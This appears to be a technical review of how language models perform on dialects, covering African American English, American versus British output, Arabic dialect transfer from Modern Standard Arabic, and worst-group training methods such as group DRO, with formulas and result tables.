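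Yang found no internal signal in the nine smaller models that would predict this loss. AAE raised the models' uncertainty about the next input token by 0.29 nats, similar to the 0.22 from character noise. The final internal state for an AAE problem was closer to that of its standard version than the states for noisy or translated problems were, yet accuracy was lowest on AAE. Perplexity did not predict the loss either, because dropping 15% of the characters raised perplexity more than rewriting the problems in AAE did.

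Noise and dialect may require different skills. A word with a missing letter is usually still recognisable, and the sentence around it keeps its structure. The AAE versions of ReDial change phrasing and grammar, and several of the errors that Lin and colleagues describe involve double negatives, comparisons, or a model mistaking instructions for remarks. Some of these rewrites may also have changed the meaning slightly, which would increase the measured loss.

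### Which variety models write

Models also tend to answer in the variety that dominates their training text. Nayeem and Rafiei built a scoring method, DiAlign, to measure this for American and British English. It takes every sequence of two to five words in a text, leaves out names and sequences made up only of very common words, and looks up how often each remaining phrase $g$ occurs in American and in British books. Each phrase gets a direction and a weight:

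$$\text{LR}(g) = \log_2 \frac{f_{\text{Am}}(g)}{f_{\text{Br}}(g)}, \qquad \delta(g) = \frac{|f_{\text{Am}}(g) - f_{\text{Br}}(g)|}{f_{\text{Am}}(g) + f_{\text{Br}}(g)}$$

Each phrase $g$ adds $|\text{LR}(g)| \times \delta(g)$ to the American or the British total, and more if it contains a word from the list of 1,813 pairs. A phrase eight times as common in British books adds 3 × 0.78, or 2.3, to the British total, while one that is 10% more common in British books adds less than 0.01. The American share is the American total divided by the sum of both totals, and the text counts as American if that share is above one half.

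The method drops any phrase that never occurs in one of the two sets of books, which may remove some of the strongest evidence. It suits frequent differences such as "at the weekend" and "on the weekend" better than rare regional words.

Ten models answered ordinary English prompts, and DiAlign classed 66 to 79% of each model's answers as American. The same method puts the American share of six training corpora at 72 to 80%, so the models seem to reproduce the mixture they learned from without increasing the American share. When Nayeem and Rafiei asked for British English, the share fell to between 30 and 51% for the seven models with at least 24 billion parameters or from large commercial developers, but stayed at 63 to 70% for the three smallest. Some of the answers still classed as American may be acceptable British English, because the two varieties share most of their phrases.

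For AAE, the surrounding text has less influence. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), researchers gave six models the start of a text and measured the perplexity of two continuations, one in AAE and one in standard English. All six gave the standard continuation the lower perplexity, whether the opening was in standard English or AAE. When asked to choose between the two continuations after an AAE opening, most models still preferred standard English, and Phi-4 chose it 59.9% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 chose each continuation about half the time after either opening, so its choices hardly depended on the dialect. Gemma 3 chose the AAE continuation 63.4% of the time after an AAE opening, which shows that a model can follow a user's dialect.

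## When does training on a standard variety carry over to its dialects?

Khalak and colleagues used 13 models to test the long-standing expectation that a model trained on Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) will also work for speakers of Arabic dialects. They found that what a model learns from MSA carries over, but much better for some tasks and dialects than for others.

### Thirteen models and a simple classifier

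All 13 models are BERT-style, so they turn text into vectors and do not write replies. Three are general models from the CAMeLBERT family, and the other ten were each trained on a single dialect.

| Model | Training text | Approximate number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CAMeLBERT-MSA | MSA | 12.6 billion |
| CAMeLBERT-DA | many dialects | 5.8 billion |
| CAMeLBERT-Mix | MSA, dialects and Classical Arabic | 17.3 billion |
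| SaudiBERT | Saudi | 2.7 billion |
| EgyBERT | Egyptian | 1.07 billion |
| DarijaBERT | Moroccan | 100 million |
| DziriBERT | Algerian | 20 million |
| AraRoBERTa (six models) | Saudi, Egyptian, Omani, Lebanese, Jordanian or Algerian | 1.9 to 45.4 million |

A model like BERT processes text in layers, and each layer computes a new vector for every token. Khalak and colleagues froze the models, took the vectors $z_\ell$ from layer $\ell$, and trained a small classifier, called a probe, on them:

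$$y_\ell = \text{softmax}(W z_\ell + b)$$

Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, and softmax turns the results into a probability for each label. A classifier this simple can learn little by itself, so if it does well, the information was probably already in the vectors. The team trained a separate probe for each layer and reported the best layer's F1 score.

There were three tasks: labelling each word's part of speech, finding the names of people, places and organisations, and deciding whether a text is positive or negative. To compare a general model $M$ with a dialect's own model, the team calculated

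$$\Delta = \frac{F1_{\text{dialect model}} - F1_{M}}{F1_{\text{dialect model}}}$$

If the Egyptian model scores 0.80 on Egyptian text and the MSA model scores 0.72, $\Delta$ is 0.10, meaning the MSA model's score is 10% lower than the Egyptian model's. A negative value means the general model did better.

### Grammar and names carry over better than sentiment

On MSA text, the MSA model outperformed the multi-dialect and mixed models in all three tasks. On dialect text, the results depended on the task.

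In part-of-speech labelling, the Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) model performed about as well as the dialect models for several varieties, and the mixed model matched or beat many of them. Khalak and colleagues attribute this to similar syntax. Abo Mokh and colleagues' treebank supports this explanation, since MSA and five city dialects used grammatical constructions at very similar rates. But EgyBERT and DziriBERT did better on their own dialects.

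The MSA model also did well at finding names. The researchers think this is because people writing in dialect often switch to MSA for names. But some of the evidence is weak. There was no public set of Gulf Arabic sentences with names marked, so the team labelled Saudi and Omani sentences automatically, using a program fine-tuned from CAMeLBERT-DA. This may favour CAMeLBERT-DA and related models. The paper is also inconsistent about the mixed model, saying in one place that it tends to trail the dialect models on names and in another that it has an advantage.

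In sentiment analysis, most of the dialect models beat the general ones, and the multi-dialect model often beat the MSA model. Khalak and colleagues point to idioms, unstandardised spelling and ways of forming negatives that are absent from MSA text, but they did not test these explanations separately. Style could matter too, because the posts are informal and the MSA model was trained on news, Wikipedia and web pages.

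Some of the test sets were tiny, so small differences between models on them mean little. The team kept a fifth of each dataset for testing, which was about 29 of the 145 sentences in the Moroccan part-of-speech data.

A more controlled experiment supports the finding that training on MSA carries over to dialects. *The Interplay of Variant, Size, and Task Type* (Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues, 2021) built the CAMeLBERT models with the same tokenizer, settings and number of training steps, so that they differed only in training text. The models were then fine-tuned on 12 tests, six mostly in MSA, five in dialect and one in Classical Arabic. The table shows average scores out of 100.

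| Pretraining text | Size | MSA tests | Dialect tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 107 GB | 83.4 | 74.2 |
| One sixteenth of the MSA text | 6 GB | 82.3 | 73.9 |
| Dialects | 54 GB | 80.1 | 72.9 |
| MSA, dialects and Classical Arabic | 167 GB | 82.1 | 74.4 |

The Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) model scored higher than the dialect model even on the dialect tests, and so did a model trained on only a sixteenth of the MSA text. Most of the difference comes from one test, predicting which of 21 countries a tweet is from. None of the five dialect tests covers sentiment, where Khalak and colleagues found that MSA models do worst.

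The MSA model may also have been trained on a fair amount of dialect. Its training text included OSCAR, a large collection of web pages. When Boukhalfa and colleagues ran a classifier on other Arabic web text, it labelled about 15% of the text as something other than MSA. Inoue and colleagues found that, for most of the dialect tests, the MSA corpus contained at least as many of the test words as the dialect corpus did. Some of the apparent transfer could therefore be direct learning from unlabelled dialect text.

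### How similar are the models' representations?

Probes cover only the tasks that researchers choose. Khalak and colleagues therefore also compared the models' vectors directly, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). Both models read the same $n$ sentences. The matrix $X$ holds one model's vectors, with a row for each sentence, and $Y$ holds the other's. After subtracting each column's average,

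$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The formula is easier to interpret in terms of two tables, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, which give the dot product between every pair of sentences according to each model. The numerator equals $\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}$, and the denominator is $\lVert K \rVert_F \lVert L \rVert_F$. CKA is thus the cosine similarity between the two tables. It is 1 if both models see the same pattern of similarities among the sentences, even if their vectors look completely different.

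The team used 2,000 sentences per city from a travel phrase collection with parallel versions in MSA and 25 city dialects. The average similarity between the MSA model and a dialect model was always below 0.8, even when both processed the same text. It was lowest when the MSA model processed the MSA version and the dialect model processed the dialect version.

Khalak and colleagues conclude that MSA models miss nuances of the dialects and that dialect models miss nuances of MSA. But the comparison lacks a baseline. Two MSA models trained on different text would also score below 1, and it is hard to interpret a score of 0.8 without knowing how far below. The measure also failed to predict performance, since DziriBERT was the second most similar to the MSA model, after SaudiBERT, but did poorly on MSA text.

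### Does distance from MSA predict the loss?

Neighbouring dialects usually resemble each other, and the resemblance fades with distance, a pattern linguists call a dialect continuum. If transfer from MSA follows this pattern, it should weaken with distance from where MSA is spoken, but MSA is not the local dialect of any region. Khalak and colleagues chose Yemen as the reference point because several studies have found Yemeni Arabic close to Classical Arabic, the ancestor of MSA. They acknowledge that the choice is debatable. One earlier study found Palestinian Arabic especially close to MSA, though it did not include Gulf dialects, and another found that the dialect of Muscat, Oman, was the closest.

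The dialect models scored lower on MSA text the farther their country was from Yemen. This result shows how well models trained on dialect handle MSA, but most users care about the opposite direction, from MSA to dialect.

The pattern could also come from the amount of training text. SaudiBERT was trained on 2.7 billion tokens, EgyBERT on 1.07 billion, and the Moroccan and Algerian models on at most 100 million, so the models farther from Yemen were also trained on much less text. Among the six AraRoBERTa models, the Egyptian one, trained on 37.2 million tokens, did better on MSA than the Omani one, trained on 3.8 million, although Oman borders Yemen and Egypt does not. The amount of text seems to have mattered more than distance in that case.

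A more direct approach is to compare how many words each dialect shares with MSA with how much accuracy models lose on it. Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025) provide data for both in *DialectalArabicMMLU*. They had people translate 3,135 exam questions into MSA and five dialects, and tested 19 language models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Word overlap in the table is the number of shared word forms divided by the number of all word forms, as in *BanglaDial-Abuse*. Accuracy loss is relative to the models' average of 51.9% on MSA.

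| Dialect | Word overlap with MSA | Average accuracy | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi | 0.70 | 48.2% | 3.7 |
| Emirati | 0.61 | 49.8% | 2.1 |
| Egyptian | 0.59 | 48.9% | 3.0 |
| Syrian | 0.51 | 46.6% | 5.3 |
| Moroccan | 0.41 | 45.0% | 6.9 |

Models tend to lose more on dialects that share fewer words with MSA (the correlation between overlap and loss is −0.80), but with only five dialects, this is suggestive at best. The data also fit the distance explanation, since Morocco is the farthest of the five countries from Yemen. They fit a Palestinian anchor less well, since Syrian Arabic, a close relative of Palestinian, had the second-largest loss.

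Word overlap also depends on the subject. An earlier study of travel phrases found Saudi Arabic much farther from MSA and Moroccan relatively closer. Exam questions are full of technical terms, which speakers of many dialects take from MSA.

### When one dialect's training text harms another

A model trained on many dialects uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on one dialect can improve its performance on another where the two agree, but it can also harm that performance. For example, learning that *nktb* means "we write" in Cairo can make a model worse at learning that it means "I write" in Rabat. Researchers call this negative interference.

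Khalak and colleagues found signs of interference between dialects in those with a lot of text. EgyBERT usually did better on Egyptian than the multi-dialect model, which was trained on 5.8 billion tokens, more than five times as many. Saudi models also usually beat the general models on Saudi text. The general models did better on Lebanese and Jordanian, whose own models were trained on fewer than 4 million tokens. Training on related dialects helps a dialect with little text more than the interference hurts it, but helps less when the dialect has plenty of its own text.

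The evidence for interference is indirect, because EgyBERT and the multi-dialect model differ in vocabulary, training settings and sources of text, as well as in the dialects they were trained on. A stricter test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the other dialects.

The CAMeLBERT experiment compared a model trained only on Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) with one trained on the same MSA text plus dialects and Classical Arabic. The mixed model scored 1.3 points lower on the MSA tests. But both models trained for a million steps, and the mixed model spent only about two thirds of them on MSA, so it may have done worse because it had less training on MSA, not because the other varieties interfered. On the dialect tests it scored 0.2 points higher than the MSA model, which is too little to count as a clear benefit.

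Training a single model on several dialects raises the same trade-off that Erdmann and colleagues found between joint and mapped word embeddings.

### DziriBERT and the amount of training text

Khalak and colleagues conclude that dialect models consistently beat general ones only when trained on substantial dialect text. DziriBERT is an exception. It often beat the general models on Algerian after training on 20 million tokens, about half as many as the Egyptian AraRoBERTa and 1/290 as many as the multi-dialect model.

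The original evaluation suggests why. In *DziriBERT*, Abdaoui, Oussalah and colleagues (2021) trained the model for 50 passes over 1.1 million tweets they had collected from Algerian cities, about 150 MB of text. Training took ten days on one graphics processor. They fine-tuned it and seven other models on two collections of Algerian text. Twifil contains tweets mostly in Arabic letters, and Narabizi contains sentences only in Latin letters. The table gives accuracy for some of the models.

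| Model | Pretraining text | Twifil, sentiment | Twifil, emotion | Narabizi, sentiment | Narabizi, topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DziriBERT | 150 MB | 80.5% | 70.4% | 63.5% | 62.8% |
| MARBERT | 128 GB | 80.6% | 70.2% | 58.0% | 49.0% |
| CAMeLBERT-Mix | 167 GB | 77.7% | 69.1% | 49.4% | 47.0% |
| CAMeLBERT-DA | 54 GB | 75.2% | 66.0% | 40.9% | 43.7% |

MARBERT was trained on Modern Standard Arabic and dialect text, including tweets, and its training data was more than 800 times the size of DziriBERT's. The two models scored about the same on tweets. DziriBERT's large lead came on text written in Latin letters, where it scored 13.8 points higher than MARBERT in topic classification.

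People in Algeria often write their dialect in Latin letters. Abdaoui and colleagues cite a survey that found about three quarters of Algerian online content was in dialect, and 62% of that was in Latin letters. Inoue and colleagues removed every line without Arabic characters from the CAMeLBERT training text. The remaining text therefore contained hardly any Algerian in the form that many Algerians use, and adding several billion more words in Arabic letters would not have fixed this. This probably affected the comparison by Khalak and colleagues too, because their Algerian part-of-speech data came from Narabizi, which is written in Latin letters.

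DziriBERT's lead is limited to Algerian. Abdaoui and colleagues found that it made more errors than MARBERT on tweets in MSA or in other dialects, so it is a weak model of Arabic in general.

Whether a dialect model outperforms general models seems to depend on how much of its training text resembles what people write in that dialect, including the alphabet they use, and on how poorly the general models cover the dialect. The total amount of text does not decide the outcome, although some minimum is probably necessary, since the Algerian AraRoBERTa, with 1.9 million tokens, did worse than DziriBERT. The two models also differ in vocabulary and training settings, so the comparison doesn't show where that minimum lies.

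### Translation and speech recognition

Earlier work on other languages had found that the size of the loss is hard to predict. Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023), in *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, tested translation systems on 30 dialects and speech recognition systems on 33, covering seven languages in each task. They looked for properties of a dialect that correlate with a small loss.

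The best predictor of performance on a dialect was how similar its vocabulary was to that of the variety the systems handled best. Researchers measured this by comparing rankings of the hundred most common words in each. The correlation with performance was 0.69 for translation from the dialect into English and 0.48 for translation into the dialect. In speech recognition, similar vocabulary was associated with fewer errors (correlations of −0.57 and −0.70). Even the strongest correlation explains only about half of the variation.

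Wealth and population were poor predictors. The size of a country's economy had no significant correlation with performance. Income per person correlated weakly with better translation into English (0.31) but also with worse speech recognition by multilingual models. Population mattered little for translation.

Adding dialect text had equally uneven effects. The team fine-tuned two translation models, NLLB from Meta and OpusMT from the University of Helsinki, on 30 different amounts of text in Low German and Vernacular Malay. The same Malay text improved OpusMT quickly and NLLB hardly at all. Low German text improved OpusMT's translations into English, but its translations into Low German stayed poor.

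Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that more training data widens the gap between a standard variety and its dialects, because the translation systems that did better on the standard variety often had larger drops in performance on the dialects. But those systems also differ in design, and a system that does badly on the standard variety has less room to do worse on a dialect. In speech recognition, by contrast, the worst system, Whisper, varied most between dialects.

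Recent results for Arabic speech are just as uneven. *Arab Voices* (2026) reports word error rates (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number spoken) for 14 systems. The lowest error from any system was 35% for Egyptian and for the dialect of Sana'a in Yemen, 71% for Iraqi and 80% for Moroccan. Baghdad and Cairo are both about 2,000 kilometres from Sana'a, so distance from Yemen cannot explain why the lowest error for Iraqi was twice that for Egyptian. No system was best for every dialect. Qwen3-Omni had the lowest error for Sana'a, but its error for Egyptian was 69%, twice that of the best system.

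Systems are also still worse at writing a dialect than at understanding it. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) found that language models translate better into MSA than into dialects, although the scoring methods may exaggerate the difference. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. Two smaller models, Hala 9B and Qwen 3 8B, wrote MSA when asked to translate MSA into dialect, and their output scored 0.06 and 0.14 on a dialectness scale from 0 to 1.

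### Do larger mixed models change the picture?

The models that Khalak and colleagues tested are small by current standards. *Jais 2* (2026) describes Arabic-centred models trained on over 600 billion Arabic tokens, about 35 times as much text as CAMeLBERT-Mix was trained on. The Arabic text covers MSA, 17 dialects and Arabic in Latin letters. The models were also trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of other web text, mathematics and code.

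Altakrori and colleagues tested these models on their exam questions. The table compares them with an older Jais model, a general multilingual model (Gemma 3) and a model specialised in Egyptian Arabic (Nile-Chat).

| Model | Parameters | MSA | Average of five dialects | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 13B | 13 billion | 52.0% | 47.0% | 5.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 62.6% | 58.7% | 3.9 |
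| Nile-Chat 12B | 12 billion | 63.8% | 59.9% | 3.9 |
| Jais 2 8B | 8 billion | 59.0% | 55.3% | 3.7 |
| Jais 2 70B | 72 billion | 70.7% | 67.2% | 3.5 |

The largest model, Jais 2 70B, scores 20 points higher on dialect questions than the 2023 model, Jais 13B, but the gap between Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and dialect shrank only from 5.0 to 3.5 points. The gap did not shrink when measured by relative error, since Jais 13B made about 10% more errors on dialect than on MSA and Jais 2 70B made about 12% more.

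Specialising in one dialect also mattered less than it did for the BERT models. Nile-Chat beat Gemma 3 by only 0.4 points on Egyptian questions, but by 1.5 on Moroccan and 2.1 on Saudi ones, so on this test it was somewhat better at Arabic in general. The exam questions may not reveal an advantage in everyday Egyptian, because the translators were told to keep MSA terms where they sounded natural.

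The benchmark is also limited because it scores a model by which answer option it gives the highest probability, without letting it write an answer. *Jais 3* argues that this does not suit models that reason before answering, and uses written answers instead.

Transfer can also fail between the dialects of a single country. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* compared the prestigious dialect of Cairo with Sa'idi, the second most widely spoken dialect in Egypt. It replaced one feature at a time in Sa'idi sentences with the Cairo equivalent, and with a meaningless form as a control, which gave 134 sets of sentences. Four Arabic-focused models gave the Cairo version the highest probability about 80% of the time, even though the rest of the sentence was still Sa'idi. Llama 3.1, a general multilingual model, did so about half the time. When the models ranked the Cairo version first, they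 usually ranked Sa'idi above the meaningless form, so they still treated it as Arabic.

The researchers then changed two or more features in exam questions and tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy was lower in Sa'idi than in Cairo Arabic in every comparison, by 0.8 to 3.9 points, though not every difference was statistically significant. Jais 2 8B had the largest loss, falling from 57.2% to 53.3% on one set of Egyptian questions. The meaningless forms lowered it to 48.6%, so the Sa'idi features caused a little under half as large a drop.

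Even NileChat, which had extra training on Egyptian text, lost 3.6 points on the same questions. The paper emphasises that, of the questions NileChat answered correctly in Cairo Arabic, it got about 36% wrong in Sa'idi. But of those it answered correctly in Sa'idi, it also got 31% wrong in Cairo Arabic, so most of these changes reflect an unstable model rather than a preference for one dialect.

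## Why does good average performance hide failure on a subgroup?

*Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* found that models do worse on Sa'idi than on the dialect of Cairo, but a single accuracy score for Egyptian Arabic would combine the two. The smaller the share of Sa'idi questions in the test, the less the Sa'idi result lowers the score. If 1% of the questions are in a dialect, a model can get all of them wrong and lose only one percentage point.

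Training has the same weakness, because developers generally train large language models to minimise the average loss over the training data (*RobustDebias*, 2026), and this average weights each dialect by its share of the text.

An alternative is to minimise the loss $L_g$ of whichever group $g$, such as a dialect, has the highest loss:

$$L_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a model to minimise its loss on the worst group. This limits the loss on every possible mixture of the groups, because a mixture's loss is a weighted average of the group losses and can't exceed the largest of them. If the groups are dialects and the worst-group loss is 0.7, the model's loss is at most 0.7 whatever mixture of those dialects its users write in.

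### One word in two dialects

Suppose that a certain word comes next 90% of the time in dialect A and 20% of the time in dialect B. B supplies 5% of the training text, and nothing earlier in the text shows which dialect it is in. The model then has to give the word one probability, $p$, for both dialects. Treating all other words as a single alternative, its average losses are

$$L_A(p) = -0.9\ln p - 0.1\ln(1-p), \qquad L_B(p) = -0.2\ln p - 0.8\ln(1-p)$$

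Training on the average loss minimises $0.95\,L_A + 0.05\,L_B$. The minimum is at $p = 0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.865$, calculated the same way as for the pooled keyword earlier.

Worst-group training gives a different result. Between 0.2 and 0.9, raising $p$ lowers the loss on A and raises the loss on B, so the larger loss is smallest where the two are equal. This happens at $p = 0.5$, where both losses are $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats.

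| Model | Probability of the word | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 0.865 | 0.33 | 1.63 | 0.40 |
| Equal weight on A and B | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Worst-group training | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Average training, with a cue in 80% of B texts | 0.2 with the cue, 0.893 without | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Model that always recognises the dialect | 0.9 in A, 0.2 in B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

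The average loss of 0.40 is close to the best possible value of 0.33, but the loss on B is more than three times what it could be. Worst-group training removes much of this excess, but it doubles the loss on A. Here it has the same effect as raising B's share of the training text to four sevenths. Every weighting of the two dialects gives a single value of $p$, so changing the weights can only help one dialect at the other's expense.

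A cue to the dialect removes most of the conflict. In the fourth row, 80% of B texts contain an earlier word that never occurs in A, and ordinary training on average loss lowers B's loss to 0.76 without raising A's. When the dialect is always recognized, B's loss falls to 0.50 and A's falls slightly, from 0.331 to 0.325.

It is unclear how well current models do this. *DialectLLM* (2026) reports that even Claude Opus 4.1, a leading model of 2025, struggled to identify varieties of English such as Canadian, Nigerian and Philippine English. The paper argues that a model that can't tell which variety a user speaks can't reliably understand the request. But a model doesn't need to name a dialect to predict its next word. Yang's classifier showed that a model's internal state separates AAE from standard English. Models still tend to predict standard English after an AAE opening, which suggests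 they make too little use of that information.

### When badly served users leave

A poor result for a small group can make the group smaller still. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled a service that its developers retrain on data from its current users. Let $\lambda_k$ be the number of users from group $k$, $R_k$ their average loss, $\nu(R_k)$ the fraction who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and $b_k$ the number of new users. From one round to the next,

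$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\bigl(R_k^{(t)}\bigr) + b_k$$

If a group gains $b_k$ new users each round and keeps a constant fraction $\nu$ of its existing ones, it settles at $b_k/(1-\nu)$ users. A group with 90% retention therefore ends up twice as large as one with 80% retention and the same number of newcomers. The larger group then has more weight in the next round of training, which raises the smaller group's loss and drives more of its users away.

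Equal performance at launch does not guarantee equal performance later. In a simulation, two groups started with 1,000 users each and a classifier that was about equally accurate on both. One group lost a few users by chance, and retraining shifted the classifier towards the other group. After 500 rounds, the group that had lost users had almost disappeared.

Most services don't record their users' dialects, so the team designed a method that needs no group labels. It minimises

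$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\ \ell(\theta;Z)-\eta)^2\bigr]$$

where $\ell(\theta;Z)$ is the loss on one example $Z$ and $\eta$ is a threshold. Examples with a loss below the threshold count for nothing, and the squaring makes large losses count most. With a suitable threshold, this puts an upper limit on the loss of every group above a chosen minimum size. In the simulation, it kept accuracy for the vulnerable group at about 80%.

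The researchers tested the method on autocomplete for AAE and standard American English. They trained ten language models on 366,361 tweets, five with average training and five with the new method, and varied the share of AAE between 10% and 90%. Each online worker copied ten tweets in one variety with one model's help, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system. Each combination of model and variety had 50 workers, for 1,000 in all.

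The new method raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85. Both fell slightly for standard English. By the formula above, that rise in retention would double the minority group's long-run size, from 3.3 to 6.7 times the number of newcomers per round.

These figures come from survey answers and a simulation, not from observing real users leave. The workers were copying AAE tweets and may not have spoken AAE. The language models predicted each word from only the one before it, so they had few cues to the dialect and were close to the no-cue case in the table. Workers' comments suggest they valued help with slang more than with common words, a preference the loss did not measure.

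Hashimoto and colleagues justify their objective with John Rawls's principle that a just arrangement makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. They note the usual objections, including that the principle is extremely averse to risk. In the worked example, worst-group training lowers B's loss by 0.94 nats and raises A's by only 0.36, but A supplies 19 times as much text, so the average loss rises. A developer could reasonably refuse that trade and still want a model that recognises dialect, because recognising dialect doesn't require a trade-off between the groups.

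### Language models trained mostly on something else

*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) showed that a language model can do worse on one kind of text when that text makes up a small share of its training data, though the paper studied topics rather than dialects. A model trained only on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When news made up 90% of the training text, perplexity on reviews rose to 43, even though the model still trained on 500,000 review sentences. Adding a little news helped, but performance fell sharply once reviews made up less than about 40% of the text.

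The extra news may not be the only cause. Every mixture appears to have been trained for 30,000 steps, so a model given 90% news would have spent only about a tenth of them on reviews. But a dialect in a large corpus also gets only a small share of the training steps.

Oren and colleagues tried to reduce the damage without labels. A program sorted sentences into ten topics by the words in them. Training then focused on the topics with the highest loss, up to a chosen share of the data, and largely ignored the rest. This lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, half the increase.

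Two design choices mattered. When the method looked for the worst sentences instead of the worst topics, perplexity rose above 80, because the worst sentences were often garbled. Pure loss is also a bad guide to which topic needs help, since some kinds of text are harder to predict than others. News is less predictable than reviews, so a method that compared raw losses spent nearly all its effort on news. The researchers therefore subtracted an estimate $H_z$ of the lowest loss that any model could reach on topic $z$, and compared the excess:

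$$\text{excess}_z = L_z(\theta) - H_z$$

This also changes the answer in the worked example. The best possible losses are 0.33 on A and 0.50 on B. Both groups have the same excess loss at $p = 0.56$, where their losses are 0.60 and 0.78. Plain worst-group training pushes $p$ down to 0.5 because B is harder to predict even for a perfect model.

### Why a larger weight can have no effect

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) studied groups in which a normally useful clue is misleading. In the Waterbirds images, water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, words such as "never" usually signal that the second sentence contradicts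 the first, but in some pairs they don't.

Their training method keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. At each step, it measures the loss on an example from group $g$, raises that group's weight, and rescales the weights to sum to 1:

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell}, \qquad q \leftarrow \frac{q}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}}$$

It then updates the model with a step proportional to $q_g$. A group with a persistently high loss thus has more and more influence.

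At first, worst-group training often made little difference. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% with either average or worst-group training. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, including those in the smallest group. Training loss was therefore close to zero for all groups, which satisfied both objectives, and the failure appeared only on new examples.

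Group DRO worked once the researchers stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalising large parameters or by ending training early. The table gives accuracy on new examples after the researchers tuned these settings for each method. Equal sampling means drawing training examples from every group equally often.

| Dataset | Average training: all / worst group | Equal sampling: all / worst group | Group DRO: all / worst group |
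|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points but raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. Equal sampling did nearly as well on the image datasets, but on MultiNLI it did worse than ordinary training, apparently because it overemphasised one rare group and this hurt performance on the others.

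Giving dialect sentences more weight may achieve nothing when a model is fine-tuned on a few hundred of them, because it can memorise them. In pretraining, a model can't fit the whole corpus, so giving one variety more weight does change what it learns.

### The WILDS benchmark

The early studies covered only a few datasets. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collected ten datasets with realistic differences between training and use. It distinguishes domain generalisation, where a model meets groups that were absent from its training data, from subpopulation shift, where the groups are the same but their proportions change.

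The clearest case of subpopulation shift is CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Koh and colleagues measured accuracy separately on the toxic and the harmless comments that mention each of eight groups of people, such as women or Christians. A standard model was right on 92.2% of all comments but only 56.0% of those in the worst of these categories. Group DRO raised the worst figure to 70.0%, still 22 points below the standard model's average. Two other methods reached about 66%, which the researchers attribute to drawing more examples from the rare groups.

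Group DRO did not help on the other nine datasets. For instance, a model that predicted star ratings from Amazon reviews was right 71.9% of the time on average, but only 53.8% of the time for the reviewer at the tenth percentile. With group DRO, accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile was 53.3%. The test reviewers were new to the model, so improving its accuracy on the training reviewer it did worst on did not necessarily help them.

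These gaps are larger than usual because Koh and colleagues included only datasets where performance dropped substantially. CivilComments groups comments by the people they mention, so it doesn't measure how well a model handles comments by people who write in AAE.

A performance gap between groups doesn't always come from their share of the data. Koh and colleagues also tested models that predict, from New York police stops, whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. The models did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops. Training on those groups alone did not help, and the researchers suggest that biased policing had made the records for these groups noisier. Similarly, in the depression study by Rai and colleagues, training on Black participants' posts did not improve predictions for them.

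### Scale, data and later training

Researchers have since applied group DRO to language models. According to *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 2023 method called DoReMi runs it on a small model to choose how much text from each source to use in pretraining a larger one. Other methods use it when training on human preferences. According to the same paper, a few extreme examples can dominate the worst case, and one variant discards some of the examples with the highest loss.

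Making models larger does not reliably narrow the gap between groups. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) tested models on maths problems in several languages, changing details such as names and numbers. The median drop in accuracy was nearly three times as large in Twi, a language of Ghana, as in Chinese. Larger Gemma models lost more accuracy than smaller ones, while larger GPT-OSS models lost less. Gemini 3.0 Flash was more robust than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so newer models may improve for reasons other than size.

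Image models show a similar pattern. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared models on pictures of cars in which the background and a nearby object either matched the type of car or were misleading. The rank correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both clues matched, but only 0.16 when both were misleading. The amount of training data correlated with accuracy in every subgroup.

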